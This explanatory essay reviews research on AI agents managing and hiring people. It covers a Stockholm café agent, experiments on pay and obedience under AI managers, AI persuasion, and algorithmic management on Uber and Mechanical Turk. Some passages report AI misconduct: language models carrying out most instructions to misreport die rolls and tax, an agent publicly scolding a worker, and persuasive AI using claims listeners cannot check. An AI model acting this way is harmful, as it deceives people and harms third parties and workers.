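The baristas have a good deal of say over how they work. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. They later put the agent's strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame". Staff who make fun of their boss in front of customers presumably aren't worried about being paid. Alvarez, by contrast, was waiting for $270 when the agent told him off, and he sent the video.

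A job with a guaranteed wage still may not last. The Associated Press article *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) reported in May that the café had taken in more than $5,700 since opening and had less than $5,000 of its budget left.

Grzelczak also knows which company to complain to. *digital boss, part one* (of poets & processors, 2026) is an anonymous account by a worker who did not know even that. The worker spent a couple of months doing small tasks on a platform for training AI models, earned roughly $2,000 and chose their own hours, but never spoke to anyone. Requests for a week off and complaints about assignments went to what seemed to be a machine "programmed to seem caring". Then the worker received an email in the middle of the night removing them from the project without giving a reason.

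The author concluded that the boss was "almost certainly an algorithm", but this is a guess, since a human manager could have sent the same email. After months of work, the author still couldn't tell whether a person had made the decision, and so had nobody obvious to appeal to.

### When managers and workers imagine AI copies of managers

Office workers may meet another sort of AI manager that imitates a person they already know. In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied what people expect from "manager clone agents", AI systems trained on a manager's messages and decisions to act on that manager's behalf. They ran six two-hour workshops with 13 managers and 10 workers. Participants first recalled times when a manager's presence or absence had mattered. They then wrote a short story about a clone in the manager's place, and the rest of the group responded as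 if they worked in that story.

The participants came up with four uses for a clone:

- It could attend meetings when the manager was away.
- It could carry information up and down the hierarchy.
- It could handle routine approvals.
- It could coach more people than the manager had time for.

Workers saw some advantages for themselves. One hoped that a clone would keep a record when the boss said different things on different days, and another said it wouldn't lose its temper. RentAHuman's co-founder Patricia Tani says in Becher's article that agents also won't yell at workers or play office politics. The lobster agent's public scolding of Alvarez suggests that an agent's behavior depends on how someone sets it up.

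Managers and workers both expected to take the blame for a clone's mistakes. One manager imagined coming back to find that he had "carried a lot of blame" for things his clone had said. A worker thought she would probably "take the fall" if she followed a clone's advice and it turned out badly. Both were worried about becoming a moral crumple zone, a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it.

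Most participants were reluctant to use clones, at least in some situations, but doubted that workers could refuse. A manager and a worker predicted that employers would replace people who said no. Another worker thought refusal would succeed in industries where talent is scarce, which would make it depend on bargaining power. Participants suggested a protected right to ask for a human, along with appeals through a union or other third party. One worker wanted a person to review every decision about hiring, firing or promotion. Under that rule, a person would have had to review the café agent's job offers, which Fortune says it made autonomously.

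People disagreed about which conversations need a real person. A vice-president called onboarding sessions repetitive and was happy to leave them to a clone, but a worker with a year or two of experience said new employees need a real person during onboarding.

All of this is imagined, and the format encouraged people to exaggerate. The participants were employees in formal organisations, mostly in their twenties and early thirties, and the workers spoke in front of managers. Hu and colleagues rotated the speaking order and urged workers to challenge the managers' ideas, but noticed that the mixed groups still found it hard to imagine alternatives to the existing hierarchy. They suggest holding sessions for workers alone.

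The participants trusted a clone because they trusted the manager it copied. Someone who takes a job from a stranger's agent has no such relationship. The participants' doubts about refusing probably apply to these workers too, and may be stronger on a marketplace where a typical listing has 29 applicants.

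## Experiments on how people respond to AI managers

The managers and workers in those workshops were guessing how they would react to an AI in charge, whereas experimenters can observe how people react. Experimenters randomly assign participants to an AI or a human manager, so a difference in behaviour should come from the manager rather than from the sort of person who takes the job. However, none of these designs reproduces an open marketplace, where a worker can decline an agent's offer and look for a better one. The participants had agreed to take part, usually for a fee, before they met the AI, so their behaviour is better evidence of how people work for an AI than of whether they would choose to work for one.

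### Lower pay in a Minecraft workplace

Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, built a workplace inside Minecraft, a video game in which players mine materials and make tools. Each of 382 players played three ten-minute rounds. The goal in each was to make an iron pickaxe, which takes a chain of smaller steps that a player can approach in several ways. After each round, a manager rated the worker as a beginner, intermediate or advanced player, and the rating set the bonus at nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents.

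Chance decided which of four kinds of manager a worker got:

- A human manager was another participant who had finished the training task early.
- An AI-advised human saw a recommendation from the rule-based AI before deciding.
- The rule-based AI judged how fast the worker moved through the steps towards a pickaxe.
- The video-trained AI had learned from the ratings that crowdworkers gave to recorded games.

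Both AI managers were working programs, though neither was a language model, and workers couldn't talk to a manager of any kind.

| Who did the rating | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average bonus per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| AI-advised human | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |
| Video-trained AI | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents |
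| Workers themselves, beforehand | 8% | 61% | 31% | About 28 cents, had managers agreed |

The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than human managers did, but its workers found their ratings just as fair and showed no clear loss of motivation. The video-trained AI paid about 60% less, and its workers found their ratings less fair and were less motivated.

The ratings explain part of this. The rule-based AI rarely called workers advanced or beginners. It put nearly nine in ten in the middle, where most had put themselves. Dong and colleagues found that it was much less likely than human managers to rate people above their own estimate, but they found no clear evidence that it rated people below it more often. Much of the saving probably came from giving fewer workers a higher rating than they had given themselves, and workers who don't know that a human might have paid them 50 cents have little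 to resent. The video-trained AI called almost half its workers beginners and paid them nothing, although only 8% of workers had described themselves that way.

Workers also reacted less strongly to the rule-based AI's ratings. Under human managers, workers who got the rating they expected scored its fairness 0.72 points higher than those who got a worse one, and workers who got a better rating than expected scored it 1.30 points higher. Under the rule-based AI, these gaps were roughly 0.31 and 0.61. Workers were more motivated in a round when they had found the previous one fairer, so a low rating that reduced perceived fairness less should also have reduced motivation less. There was no clear sign that workers reacted less strongly to the video-trained AI's ratings.

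### Why the workers didn't protest

Dong and colleagues attribute the result to a "muted emotional response" to AI evaluation. They argue that people take a poor rating from an algorithm less personally because they tend to see algorithms as impartial and without intentions. The results for AI-advised humans give this explanation some support. Their ratings leaned towards the rule-based AI's but came from a person, and workers' sense of fairness again depended on how the rating compared with their own.

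But the two AI managers looked identical to workers, who saw the same robot figure with the same label. Workers still reacted badly to the video-trained AI, so looking like an impartial machine was not enough to calm them. Dong and colleagues asked about fairness, enjoyment, effort, pressure and a sense of choice, but reported no measure of anger or hurt, so the idea that workers' emotions were muted is an inference. They accept that the size of the cuts, the way the video-trained AI judged people, or both may explain why its workers reacted badly.

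The claim that motivation held up under the rule-based AI is also less certain than it sounds. Motivation fell by an estimated 0.07 points under that AI (95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.05) and by an estimated 0.14 points under the video-trained AI (from a fall of 0.26 to a fall of 0.01). These intervals overlap so much that the two AIs may have affected motivation about equally.

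The amounts of money involved were also small. Everyone received $7.80 for taking part, so a 40% cut in the bonus came to 33 cents over three rounds, or about 4% of a human-managed worker's total pay. Many people who would accept losing 33 cents would object to losing 40% of their wages. The human managers were also distributing the researchers' money, and they received a fixed 50 cents a round whatever they decided. A principal spending their own budget might have paid as little as the AI did.

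Dong and colleagues list other limits. Their workers were 26 on average and 70% male, and the job lasted about 40 minutes. Workers couldn't communicate with one another, so they couldn't complain collectively or find out what other managers paid. That restriction probably matters most, because "tolerating" lower pay normally implies knowing that it is lower.

The experiment is closer to the moment when an agent judges Owen's video than to the moment when it offers him $25, because the Minecraft workers learned what they had earned afterwards, whereas RentAHuman's workers see a price before they start. The result therefore bears mainly on the power to release payment. Workers who feel fairly treated may still be underpaid, since people can be content with an exploitative deal.

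### Other experiments with AI managers and judges

The wider evidence on AI managers is mixed. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment on Mechanical Turk in which participants performed about equally well under AI and human managers and reported similar motivation and fairness. In a survey from the same study, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. The review also covers five experiments in which people under algorithmic management reported lower status and more negative emotions. In some of these, a manager built on GPT-3 gave live instructions and feedback. The negative emotions are hard to reconcile with a muted emotional response, unless people dislike having an AI manager in general but are less bothered by any particular low rating from it.

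Workers may also keep quiet because there is nobody to talk to. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), workers who got their assignments from AI systems said that the system was presumed to be right and that they had fewer chances to ask questions or negotiate exceptions. This can't explain the Minecraft result, since nobody in that experiment could talk to a manager, but it could cause the same silence on a marketplace, and it would be a worse reason for it.

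Knowing that an AI will judge their work can change how people do it. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) gave people a real task online and varied whether a human or an AI would evaluate it. People with an AI evaluator produced more, but their work was of lower quality for a given quantity, whether humans or a language model graded it. They were also more likely to use outside tools such as chatbots, but this didn't seem to account for the difference. Similarly, a worker who expects a program to check the photographs might send ten careless ones instead of four good ones. The agent's power over payment would then have shaped how they did the task without any instruction to do it that way.

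### Unethical instructions

An agent may also ask a worker to do something wrong. Researchers had tested this before the Minecraft study came out, in four experiments with about 1,700 people in all. In one, 491 people imagined being human-resources officers who had to cut the salary of Jamie Williams, a single parent earning $38,500. They first suggested a cut of between $0 and $5,000. A supervisor then told them to make it $4,151, saying that single parents take more days off. For some participants the supervisor was Alex Davie, a senior HR specialist, and for the others it was CompNet, an AI. A separate group of 151 people rated the instruction as clearly wrong, at 2.1 on a scale from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right).

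The researchers measured obedience by how far people moved towards the supervisor's figure:

obedience = (final figure − first figure) ÷ (supervisor's figure − first figure)

Someone who began at $1,000 and ended at $2,000 would score 0.32. The average score was 0.31 under the human and 0.24 under the AI. The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.24), which is small by the usual standards.

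In another experiment, which appeared to involve real money, 320 participants each recommended a bonus of up to 100 cents for a partner. The partner's profile, which participants didn't know was fictitious, described an unemployed single parent with a young child. A supervisor then proposed 8 cents, writing that such parents are often tired or distracted. Participants moved their recommendations 40% of the way to that figure when the supervisor was human and 29% when it was an AI (d = 0.29).

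Even if people tend to resist when a machine tells them to harm somebody, their resistance offers less protection in an open marketplace, where the agent doesn't need any particular worker. If nine in ten people would refuse an improper errand, and each decides independently, the chance that at least one of 29 applicants would agree is about 95%. The real chance may be higher, because people who object to an errand are less likely to apply for it.

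CompNet was also only a name and a script that the researchers wrote. Participants were responding to the idea of an AI supervisor, and that idea has probably changed now that so many people use chatbots. A more recent experiment, with ChatGPT as the authority, gave a different result.

### Conscience or a weaker boss

Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, showed 977 Americans a screen with 20 coins, each worth ten cents. One coin vanished every second until the participant pressed "Stop" and kept the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus, which happened after 12 seconds, so obeying cost $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule or gained from it. When participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3% obeyed, compared with 63.9% when they read that another person had. So AI authority doesn't seem to be weaker in every situation,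 although people in both groups may have been obeying the researchers, who put the rule on the screen.

*Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that conscience explains the lower obedience to AI over single parents, even if people obey an AI's pointless rules as readily as a human's. In its six scenario experiments, with 1,642 participants, the supervisor recommended something good. One supervisor advised people to spend 416 hours a year doing volunteer environmental work on weekends. Participants moved 67% of the way toward the recommended amount for a human manager and 34% for an algorithm, though the difference was only borderline significant after adjusting for age, gender and knowledge of AI. When the advice was to walk 14,000 steps a day for charity, the figures were 64% and 45%. People who ignore an AI's advice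 to help a charity aren't refusing to do something wrong, and may just give less weight to what an AI tells them.

Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to "evaluation apprehension", the worry that somebody will think badly of you. People worried less about an AI's opinion, and so followed its advice less. This would also fit the coin result, since no supervisor was watching either group.

The paper on the salary experiments favoured a different explanation, that people see less of a mind in an AI, meaning less ability to plan and to feel. Its results only partly supported this. Participants saw more mind in an AI described as powerful and capable of emotion than in one described as neither, but they obeyed both equally, moving 0.27 of the way for each AI and 0.37 for a human. Human supervisors, however, apparently lost authority when they seemed to have less of a mind. People moved 0.42 of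 the way for a thoughtful, compassionate supervisor and 0.26 for one who was poor at both planning and empathy, almost the same as for the AI in that experiment.

### Accepting less and obeying less

The results on pay and ethics seem to conflict over whether workers treat an AI as having more or less authority than a human. Workers accept worse pay from an AI without complaint, but they disregard its instructions.

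Lower evaluation apprehension, or less worry about being judged, could explain why people are slower both to protest against an AI manager and to obey it. If people care little about an AI's opinion of them, a low rating insults them less and they worry less about disappointing it. However, low ratings from the video-trained AI clearly bothered workers, which counts against this explanation.

People were no less willing to follow ChatGPT's rule about the coins. This counts against another possible explanation, that people apply different norms to prices and orders. Under those norms, they may let a machine set a price, as a vending machine does, without accepting it as a boss. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) treats transaction and hierarchy as separate functions of a relationship, each with its own rules about what is appropriate.

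A simpler explanation is that the experiments gave people different tasks and options. In the Minecraft experiment, only the worker lost money, and the worker had no way to refuse the rating. In the salary scenarios, someone else stood to lose, and participants could disobey by typing a different number. People may have protested less in Minecraft and obeyed less in the salary scenarios largely because the first design made protest hard and the second made disobedience easy. Researchers could test this by having one AI both cut people's pay and ask them to harm a third party, while letting them leave at any point. Until then, it is too early to treat the contrast as a settled fact about human psychology.

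### Persuading and bargaining

An agent can also try to persuade people to accept a task. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, most of which were attempts to change someone's view of a British policy. Elite debaters, who had helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours, shifted opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a neutral chat. AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

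The fundraising experiment is closer to hiring, because the persuader needed people to act. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to professional canvassers, whose firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity, gave 6.6 pence more than people who had chatted about something else. Those who talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more than that same comparison group, an increase over three times as large.

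The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since had extra coaching. The number of checkable claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and listeners largely couldn't tell which claims were accurate. This is worrying for a worker who asks an agent whether an errand is legal and gets a confident 300-word answer.

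Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months there was no detectable effect on a new donation. This decline is important in politics but hardly matters when an agent hires someone, because the worker only has to stay persuaded until the errand is done. A more important limit is that the participants had signed up for a paid conversation and were giving away a windfall, and nobody tried to talk them into working or into working for less. Rogers, the WIRED reporter, received ten messages from an agent in a day and still didn't deliver the flowers.

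Evidence on bargaining over pay is thin. In the closest experiment, reported in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 116 people played job candidates negotiating with an AI hiring manager over a start date and a salary between $100,000 and $120,000. Another 174 took part in scenarios about AI agents that might withhold the truth. The experiment varied the AI's character, such as its warmth and whether it showed some of its reasoning, but had no human manager for comparison, so it can't show whether an AI gets people to accept less than a human would. Cohen and colleagues also ran 2,000 negotiations and other conversations with simulated people, whose personalities had a large influence on the results. With real participants, the AI's traits mattered more, especially its transparency, so simulated workers may be a poor guide to what real ones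 will accept.

When people have bargaining power, they can bargain harder with an AI than with a human. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 participants divided points in groups of three, where any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, though all were human. In mixed groups, players shown to others as AI earned about 18% less. When players labelled as human faced one opponent of each kind, they opened by offering 3.3 of the 12 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Telling participants that the AI was acting for a person didn't clearly help it.

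This makes it unlikely that people simply defer to machines about money. The Minecraft workers had no bargaining power, whereas Godazgar and colleagues' players could exclude the AI. A worker competing with 28 others for a listing is in a position much closer to that of the Minecraft workers. They may also not know that they are dealing with an AI, because many listings posted by software were labelled "human".

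### What principals ask an AI to do

People who delegate to an AI agent may also behave differently themselves. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does the cheating for them. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned a cent for each point reported, so reporting a six for every roll paid best. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others told a machine how to report them.

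| How the principal gave the report | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Picked example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The pattern was nearly the same in a second experiment, where people could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues explain it by the moral discomfort of asking for a lie. Someone who writes a rule that reports every roll of one as a six is openly telling the machine to lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lying to the machine and avoid thinking about it.

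Users normally instruct agents in words, so the 15% figure doesn't necessarily apply to everyone who gives an agent a goal and a budget. When principals wrote instructions in plain language, only about a quarter asked for any cheating, and in the die-roll task they asked for no more of it from machines than from human agents. In a second task, participants declared earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended machine agents to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents 85.0%, a small but real difference. So delegating to an AI doesn't by itself make people dishonest. The risk depends on how much people can leave unsaid in their instructions, which is a lot with an instruction like "get this done for under $50."

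The bigger difference was between human and AI agents. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% of them in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the principal's message reduced the models' compliance more than general reminders about honesty did. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents. The findings about principals should stay relevant longer because they depend on people and on the form of the instructions.

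When a principal with a dishonest goal uses an AI agent to hire someone, the agent turns the goal into a listing, and the worker may be the first to object. The human agents who refused to cheat suggest that many workers would object too. But those agents could read the instruction to lie, while a worker whose listing asks only for four photographs of a shopfront would see no reason to refuse.

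## Field studies of platforms run by algorithms

A worker can turn down a bad task only if they recognise it in time and can afford to refuse. Ride-hailing, delivery and online task platforms offer more than a decade of evidence on both points. Their workers are usually formally free to decline any job, but software does most of the assigning, rating and paying, a practice known as algorithmic management. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews the research and identifies six ways employers use algorithms to control workers. Employers direct them by restricting and recommending, evaluate them by recording and rating, and discipline them by replacing and rewarding. The review treats work as "contested terrain", where managers bring in technology to get more out of workers and workers resist.

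A platform can apply several of these methods to a single offer. The app may show too little information for the worker to judge the offer, record that the worker declined it, and then withhold better offers. Most of the detailed studies are about Uber.

### Accepting a job without the details

Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, studied Uber drivers for nine months from December 2014. They collected about 1,350 items, mostly posts from five online forums, and interviewed seven drivers. Drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a request and could not see the destination or the fare. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare was $5. Uber took a $1 fee and at least 20% of the rest, which left the driver at most $3.20 before petrol, even if it had taken 15 minutes to reach the passenger. Rosenblat and Stark acknowledge that drivers who post on forums may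 be unhappier than most, but satisfied drivers had the same time limit and could not see the fare either.

Hiding the destination can be defended because it stops drivers from avoiding particular neighbourhoods, and because passengers wait longer if drivers pick only the best trips. However, Yanwen Wang and colleagues found that taxi drivers who used hailing apps raised their earnings by selecting trips, according to *New study finds taxi drivers improve earnings through trip selection* (2019).

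In 2020 Uber began showing California drivers the destination and an estimated fare, and let them ask for up to five times the base fare. Hiltzik (2021), in *Uber reneges on the ‘flexibility’ it gave drivers to win their support*, connects this to the company's campaign for Proposition 22, a ballot measure that kept drivers as independent contractors. The change was close to a test of what drivers do when they can see and price a job. Uber later said that a third of California drivers had declined more than 80% of their requests, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Uber May Stop Letting Drivers See Destinations and Name Prices in California*.

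After the measure passed, Uber withdrew most of these features. Its *Upcoming changes to the driver app* (2021) announced the end of driver-set prices in April, on the grounds that 80% of riders matched with a driver who charged more than the base fare had declined the trip and not requested another. In May, Uber limited advance trip details to drivers who had accepted five of their last ten requests, because pick-up times had risen by 56%.

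All these figures come from Uber, which was using them to justify an unpopular decision. The pandemic also makes them harder to interpret, since Uber's chief executive was complaining that spring of a driver shortage, which would by itself lengthen pick-up times. Still, a third of drivers refusing four requests in five is striking. Drivers could already refuse requests, but many apparently did so far more often once they knew what they were being offered.

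Blind acceptance has since become less common in the United States. In July 2022 Uber said it would let drivers there see trip details before deciding whether to accept, as The Vibes' *Uber courts drivers by letting them pick rides at long last* (2022) reported. At the same time, the company stopped publishing fixed rates per minute and per mile, explaining in *More choice on trip requests* that drivers would now see each fare instead. The Markup asked whether the factors a spokesman had named, such as trip length and demand at the destination, were the complete list, but got no answer, as its *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) reported. Drivers could now evaluate a trip before accepting it, but they could no longer check how the fare was calculated or work out what the next trip should pay.

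Time pressure can reduce the benefit of seeing the fare before accepting a job. TUC's *The human price of dynamic pay* (2026), a campaign report from Britain's federation of trade unions, presents the accounts of 11 drivers and couriers. Mehmet, who has driven for Uber in London for almost nine years, gets six seconds to accept a job. That is long enough to read the price but not to allow for traffic, fuel and an empty drive home. Vladimir, another London driver, gives the example of a £25 trip that takes an hour and a half and leaves him £7 an hour after expenses. Khurram, a third London driver, says the app often doesn't reveal that a trip has several stops until he has accepted it. The TUC wants to abolish variable pay and presumably chose these workers accordingly, so their accounts are evidence that these problems occur but not of how common they are.

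### What a refusal costs later

When Rosenblat and Stark did their research, Uber required drivers to accept a high share of requests, such as 80% or 90%, and to cancel very few, about 5% in San Francisco. It also offered some drivers guaranteed hourly pay, typically on condition that they accepted 90% of requests, stayed online for at least 50 minutes of every hour and completed a trip each hour. A driver held to 80% can turn down two requests in ten, which may be enough to avoid the worst ones, but only if the driver can tell which they are.

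California's five-in-ten rule was much looser, and drivers who broke it lost information rather than work. But the effect was circular, because a driver who had turned down ten poor offers in a row could see destinations and fares again only after accepting the next five offers without that information.

Drivers also suspect penalties that are not in the rules. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with 15 British Uber drivers, one of whom described worrying when no offers arrive: "is it because I just rejected two just now?" The driver then accepts the next job "whether it suits me or not". Trip records showed that drivers whose pay had held up under a new pricing system tended to accept somewhat more of their offers. The difference was small, and the cause may run the other way, since drivers who get better offers have less reason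 to refuse them. But even if there is no penalty, a driver who believes in one will act much as if it existed.

Ratings affect how people do a job as well as whether they can risk refusing one. Uber drivers in Rosenblat and Stark's study needed an average of about 4.6 stars out of five over their last 500 rated trips to stay active. A driver rated only fours and fives would fall below that line once more than 40% of the ratings were fours. Drivers therefore handed out bottled water and phone chargers and tried to guess who wanted to chat. They could rarely get an unfair rating removed. Uber could also penalize a refusal directly if a passenger complained. In September 2014 its support staff wrote to a driver whom a passenger had accused of cancelling to wait for a higher fare, and warned that the driver could lose the account if Uber received more such feedback.

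Removal from the app is the heaviest penalty and the hardest to study from outside. Mohammed, an Uber driver in Lincoln, told the TUC that he found one day that he couldn't go online. An automated message listed 20 possible reasons without identifying which applied to him, and he was off the app for a year until a union helped him return. We can't tell from one man's account how common this is, and Uber may have had a reason that it didn't give him. But drivers who hear such stories can't tell which refusals are safe, so removing one person without explanation can make many others more cautious.

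### Pay that changes from job to job

Uber's British fares used to depend on time and distance, and the company kept a fixed share, first 20% and then 25%. In February 2023 it introduced "dynamic" pricing in London, which lets the passenger's price and the driver's pay vary separately. To find out what changed, 258 drivers used data-protection law to obtain their records of 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024 and gave them to Binns and colleagues.

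Drivers' average inflation-adjusted pay fell 14%, from £22.20 an hour in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after, counting all the time they were online and available. Counting only the time spent driving to passengers and carrying them, as Uber prefers, it fell 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91. Most of the loss therefore seems to have come from longer unpaid waits rather than from lower pay for driving. Among the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

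Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25%, as the company had said it would, but on some trips it kept more than half, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Its share was largest on expensive trips, where drivers also earned less per minute, so a driver who sought high fares could end up worse off.

Binns and colleagues also tested whether experience still helped drivers predict their pay. They trained statistical models on one year's trips, using more than 60 facts about each trip, and tested them on later years. The results are more mixed than the TUC's claim that predictability "collapsed". A model trained on 2022 failed completely on 2023, but one trained on 2023 accounted for 89% of the variation in pay in 2024, which suggests that the new system has a pattern drivers might eventually learn. A model trained on 2019 also accounted for 83% of the variation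 in 2024, so old knowledge can't have become useless, and some of the failures probably come from the models.

Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay, because passenger demand and the number of drivers were also changing. Their volunteers had signed up with an organisation that campaigns for gig workers, and were a tiny fraction of Britain's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers.

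Many drivers believe the software also tailors pay to each person. Claude, a courier in the TUC's collection, says that if he keeps accepting £3, "it will always come to you with £3". Mohammed reports offers of about £3.90 for a passenger close by and £7 when he waits farther away. The extra could be compensation for the longer drive. The trip records don't show what two drivers were offered for the same trip at the same moment, which is the comparison needed to settle the question.

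### Why a hirer can pay less than the work is worth

Economists can estimate how much power a hirer has over pay, even when every worker sees the same price, by measuring how many workers it loses when it pays less. The elasticity of labour supply, written *e*, is the percentage change in the number of willing workers when one hirer changes its pay by 1%. In a perfectly competitive market, *e* would be very large, because a hirer that paid a penny below the going rate would lose all its workers.

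Suppose each completed task is worth *v* to the hirer, who pays *w* for it. A 1% rise in pay costs an extra 1% of *w* for every worker who would have come anyway. It also attracts *e*% more workers, each of whom brings in *v* − *w*. Profit is highest when the cost and the gain are equal, which happens when *w* = *e*(*v* − *w*). Rearranging gives the share of the task's value that the worker receives:

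pay ÷ value to the hirer = *e* ÷ (1 + *e*)

The envelope that Ruth and Owen might deliver was worth $60 to the principal. If *e* is 4, a profit-maximising hirer pays four fifths of that, or $48. If *e* is 0.5, the hirer pays a third, or $20, and if *e* is 0.1, about $5.50.

Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018) estimated *e* for Amazon's Mechanical Turk in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*. ("Monopsony" is economists' term for this power over pay.) They collected records of more than 600,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017 and checked whether better-paid batches filled sooner. They used machine learning to adjust for other differences between tasks. They also used data from five earlier experiments in which researchers had varied pay at random.

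One of these experiments offered three groups of 600 workers a few cents to say whether an Amazon review was positive or negative. At 3 cents, 357 accepted; at 4 cents, 351; and at 5 cents, 371. Raising the pay by two thirds thus brought in about 4% more workers, too small a difference to rule out chance. The other experiments and the posted tasks also gave low figures, and Dube and colleagues put the elasticity at around 0.1, meaning that a requester who cut pay by 10% would lose about 1% of its workers. From this they infer that workers received less than 20% of the value of what they produced, using a version of the formula that treats the decision to start a task separately from the decision to do more of it.

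The low elasticity is much better established than the 20%. Nobody measured what the tasks were worth to requesters, and the inference holds only if requesters knew how workers respond to pay and maximized their profit. A psychologist posting a survey may do neither. The payments were also tiny. In one experiment, which asked people to think of uses for a brick, 68 of the 131 workers who were offered nothing agreed to do it. Willingness to do such a task for free is weak evidence of how much pay it takes to get someone to carry an envelope across town, and most people would notice the difference between $15 and $25. Errands arranged by AI agents probably have a higher elasticity than Mechanical Turk had, but nobody knows how much higher.

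The reason for the result does seem likely to carry over. Mechanical Turk had many requesters, and workers could switch between them in seconds, so competition should have pushed pay up. Dube and colleagues suggest that workers couldn't easily tell which tasks were better deals, because tasks differed in length, tedium and the chance that the requester would approve the work, and the site had no way to sort them by real hourly pay. Hiring was also concentrated, with 10% of requesters posting over 98% of the tasks in earlier research that Dube and colleagues cite. RentAHuman's listings are at least as hard to compare, because their proof requirements vary and are easy to miss.

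### Monitoring, and how workers get round it

Platforms and clients monitor online work directly because online workers rarely have passengers to rate them. Eurofound's *Online platform work in the European Union* reports a survey of 3,830 people in 15 EU countries, most of them skilled professionals. More than 40% faced intrusive control that combined surveillance with other methods, such as game-like incentives. According to WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026), three quarters reported constant time tracking, two thirds said their communications were monitored, and half worked under screen surveillance.

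Whether workers put up with algorithmic surveillance seems to depend on how legitimate they find it. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) surveyed 435 European crowdworkers in three waves. Workers who perceived more surveillance had less trust, found their treatment less fair and worried more about privacy, and these attitudes shaped whether they intended to comply with the surveillance, alter it or resist it. Among workers who perceived "decontextualization", roughly the sense that software judges their work without regard to its circumstances, trust and perceived fairness fell more sharply, but privacy concerns rose less.

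That last result suggests a trade-off for AI agents. An agent that can read an explanation of why a photograph came out dark might seem fairer than a crude time tracker, but also more intrusive, because it has to know more about the worker's day. However, van Zoonen and colleagues asked about perceptions and intentions, and workers who intend to resist may still comply because they need the money.

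Monitoring may also raise the cost of hiring. *The Hidden Costs and Benefits of Monitoring in the Gig Economy* notes that workers tend to ask for higher pay for monitored jobs. A requester that insists on video would therefore probably have to pay more than one that accepts a text message, if workers notice the requirement and have some bargaining power.

Some people also choose platform work for its flexibility. In a 2015 survey that Uber commissioned, which Rosenblat and Stark cite, 85% of respondents agreed that flexibility was a major reason for driving. A company survey deserves some suspicion, but testimony from the TUC's witnesses partly supports it. Mohammed, for example, keeps driving for now because the work fits around his master's degree. Williams and Rani (2026), in *Resilience through resistance*, note that platforms provide opportunities for women, migrants and other marginalised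 workers, though without standard labour protections. The flexibility workers have is mostly freedom over when to log in, and demand limits even that. Mehmet compares himself to a restaurant, which could open at night but has to open when people want to eat.

Workers also push back, sometimes successfully. Vladimir estimates that he accepts about 18% of the jobs Uber sends him, so an experienced driver can still refuse most offers. Uber roughly halved what it paid Larry, a driver near Austin, for one trip, but he got the money back because his dashboard camera had recorded the passenger choosing the route. Mohammed waits farther from likely passengers to draw higher offers, though this uses more fuel. Some British drivers used to ask passengers what they had paid, to work out Uber's cut, until Uber banned the question. The 258 drivers who pooled their records used the law to get around that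 ban.

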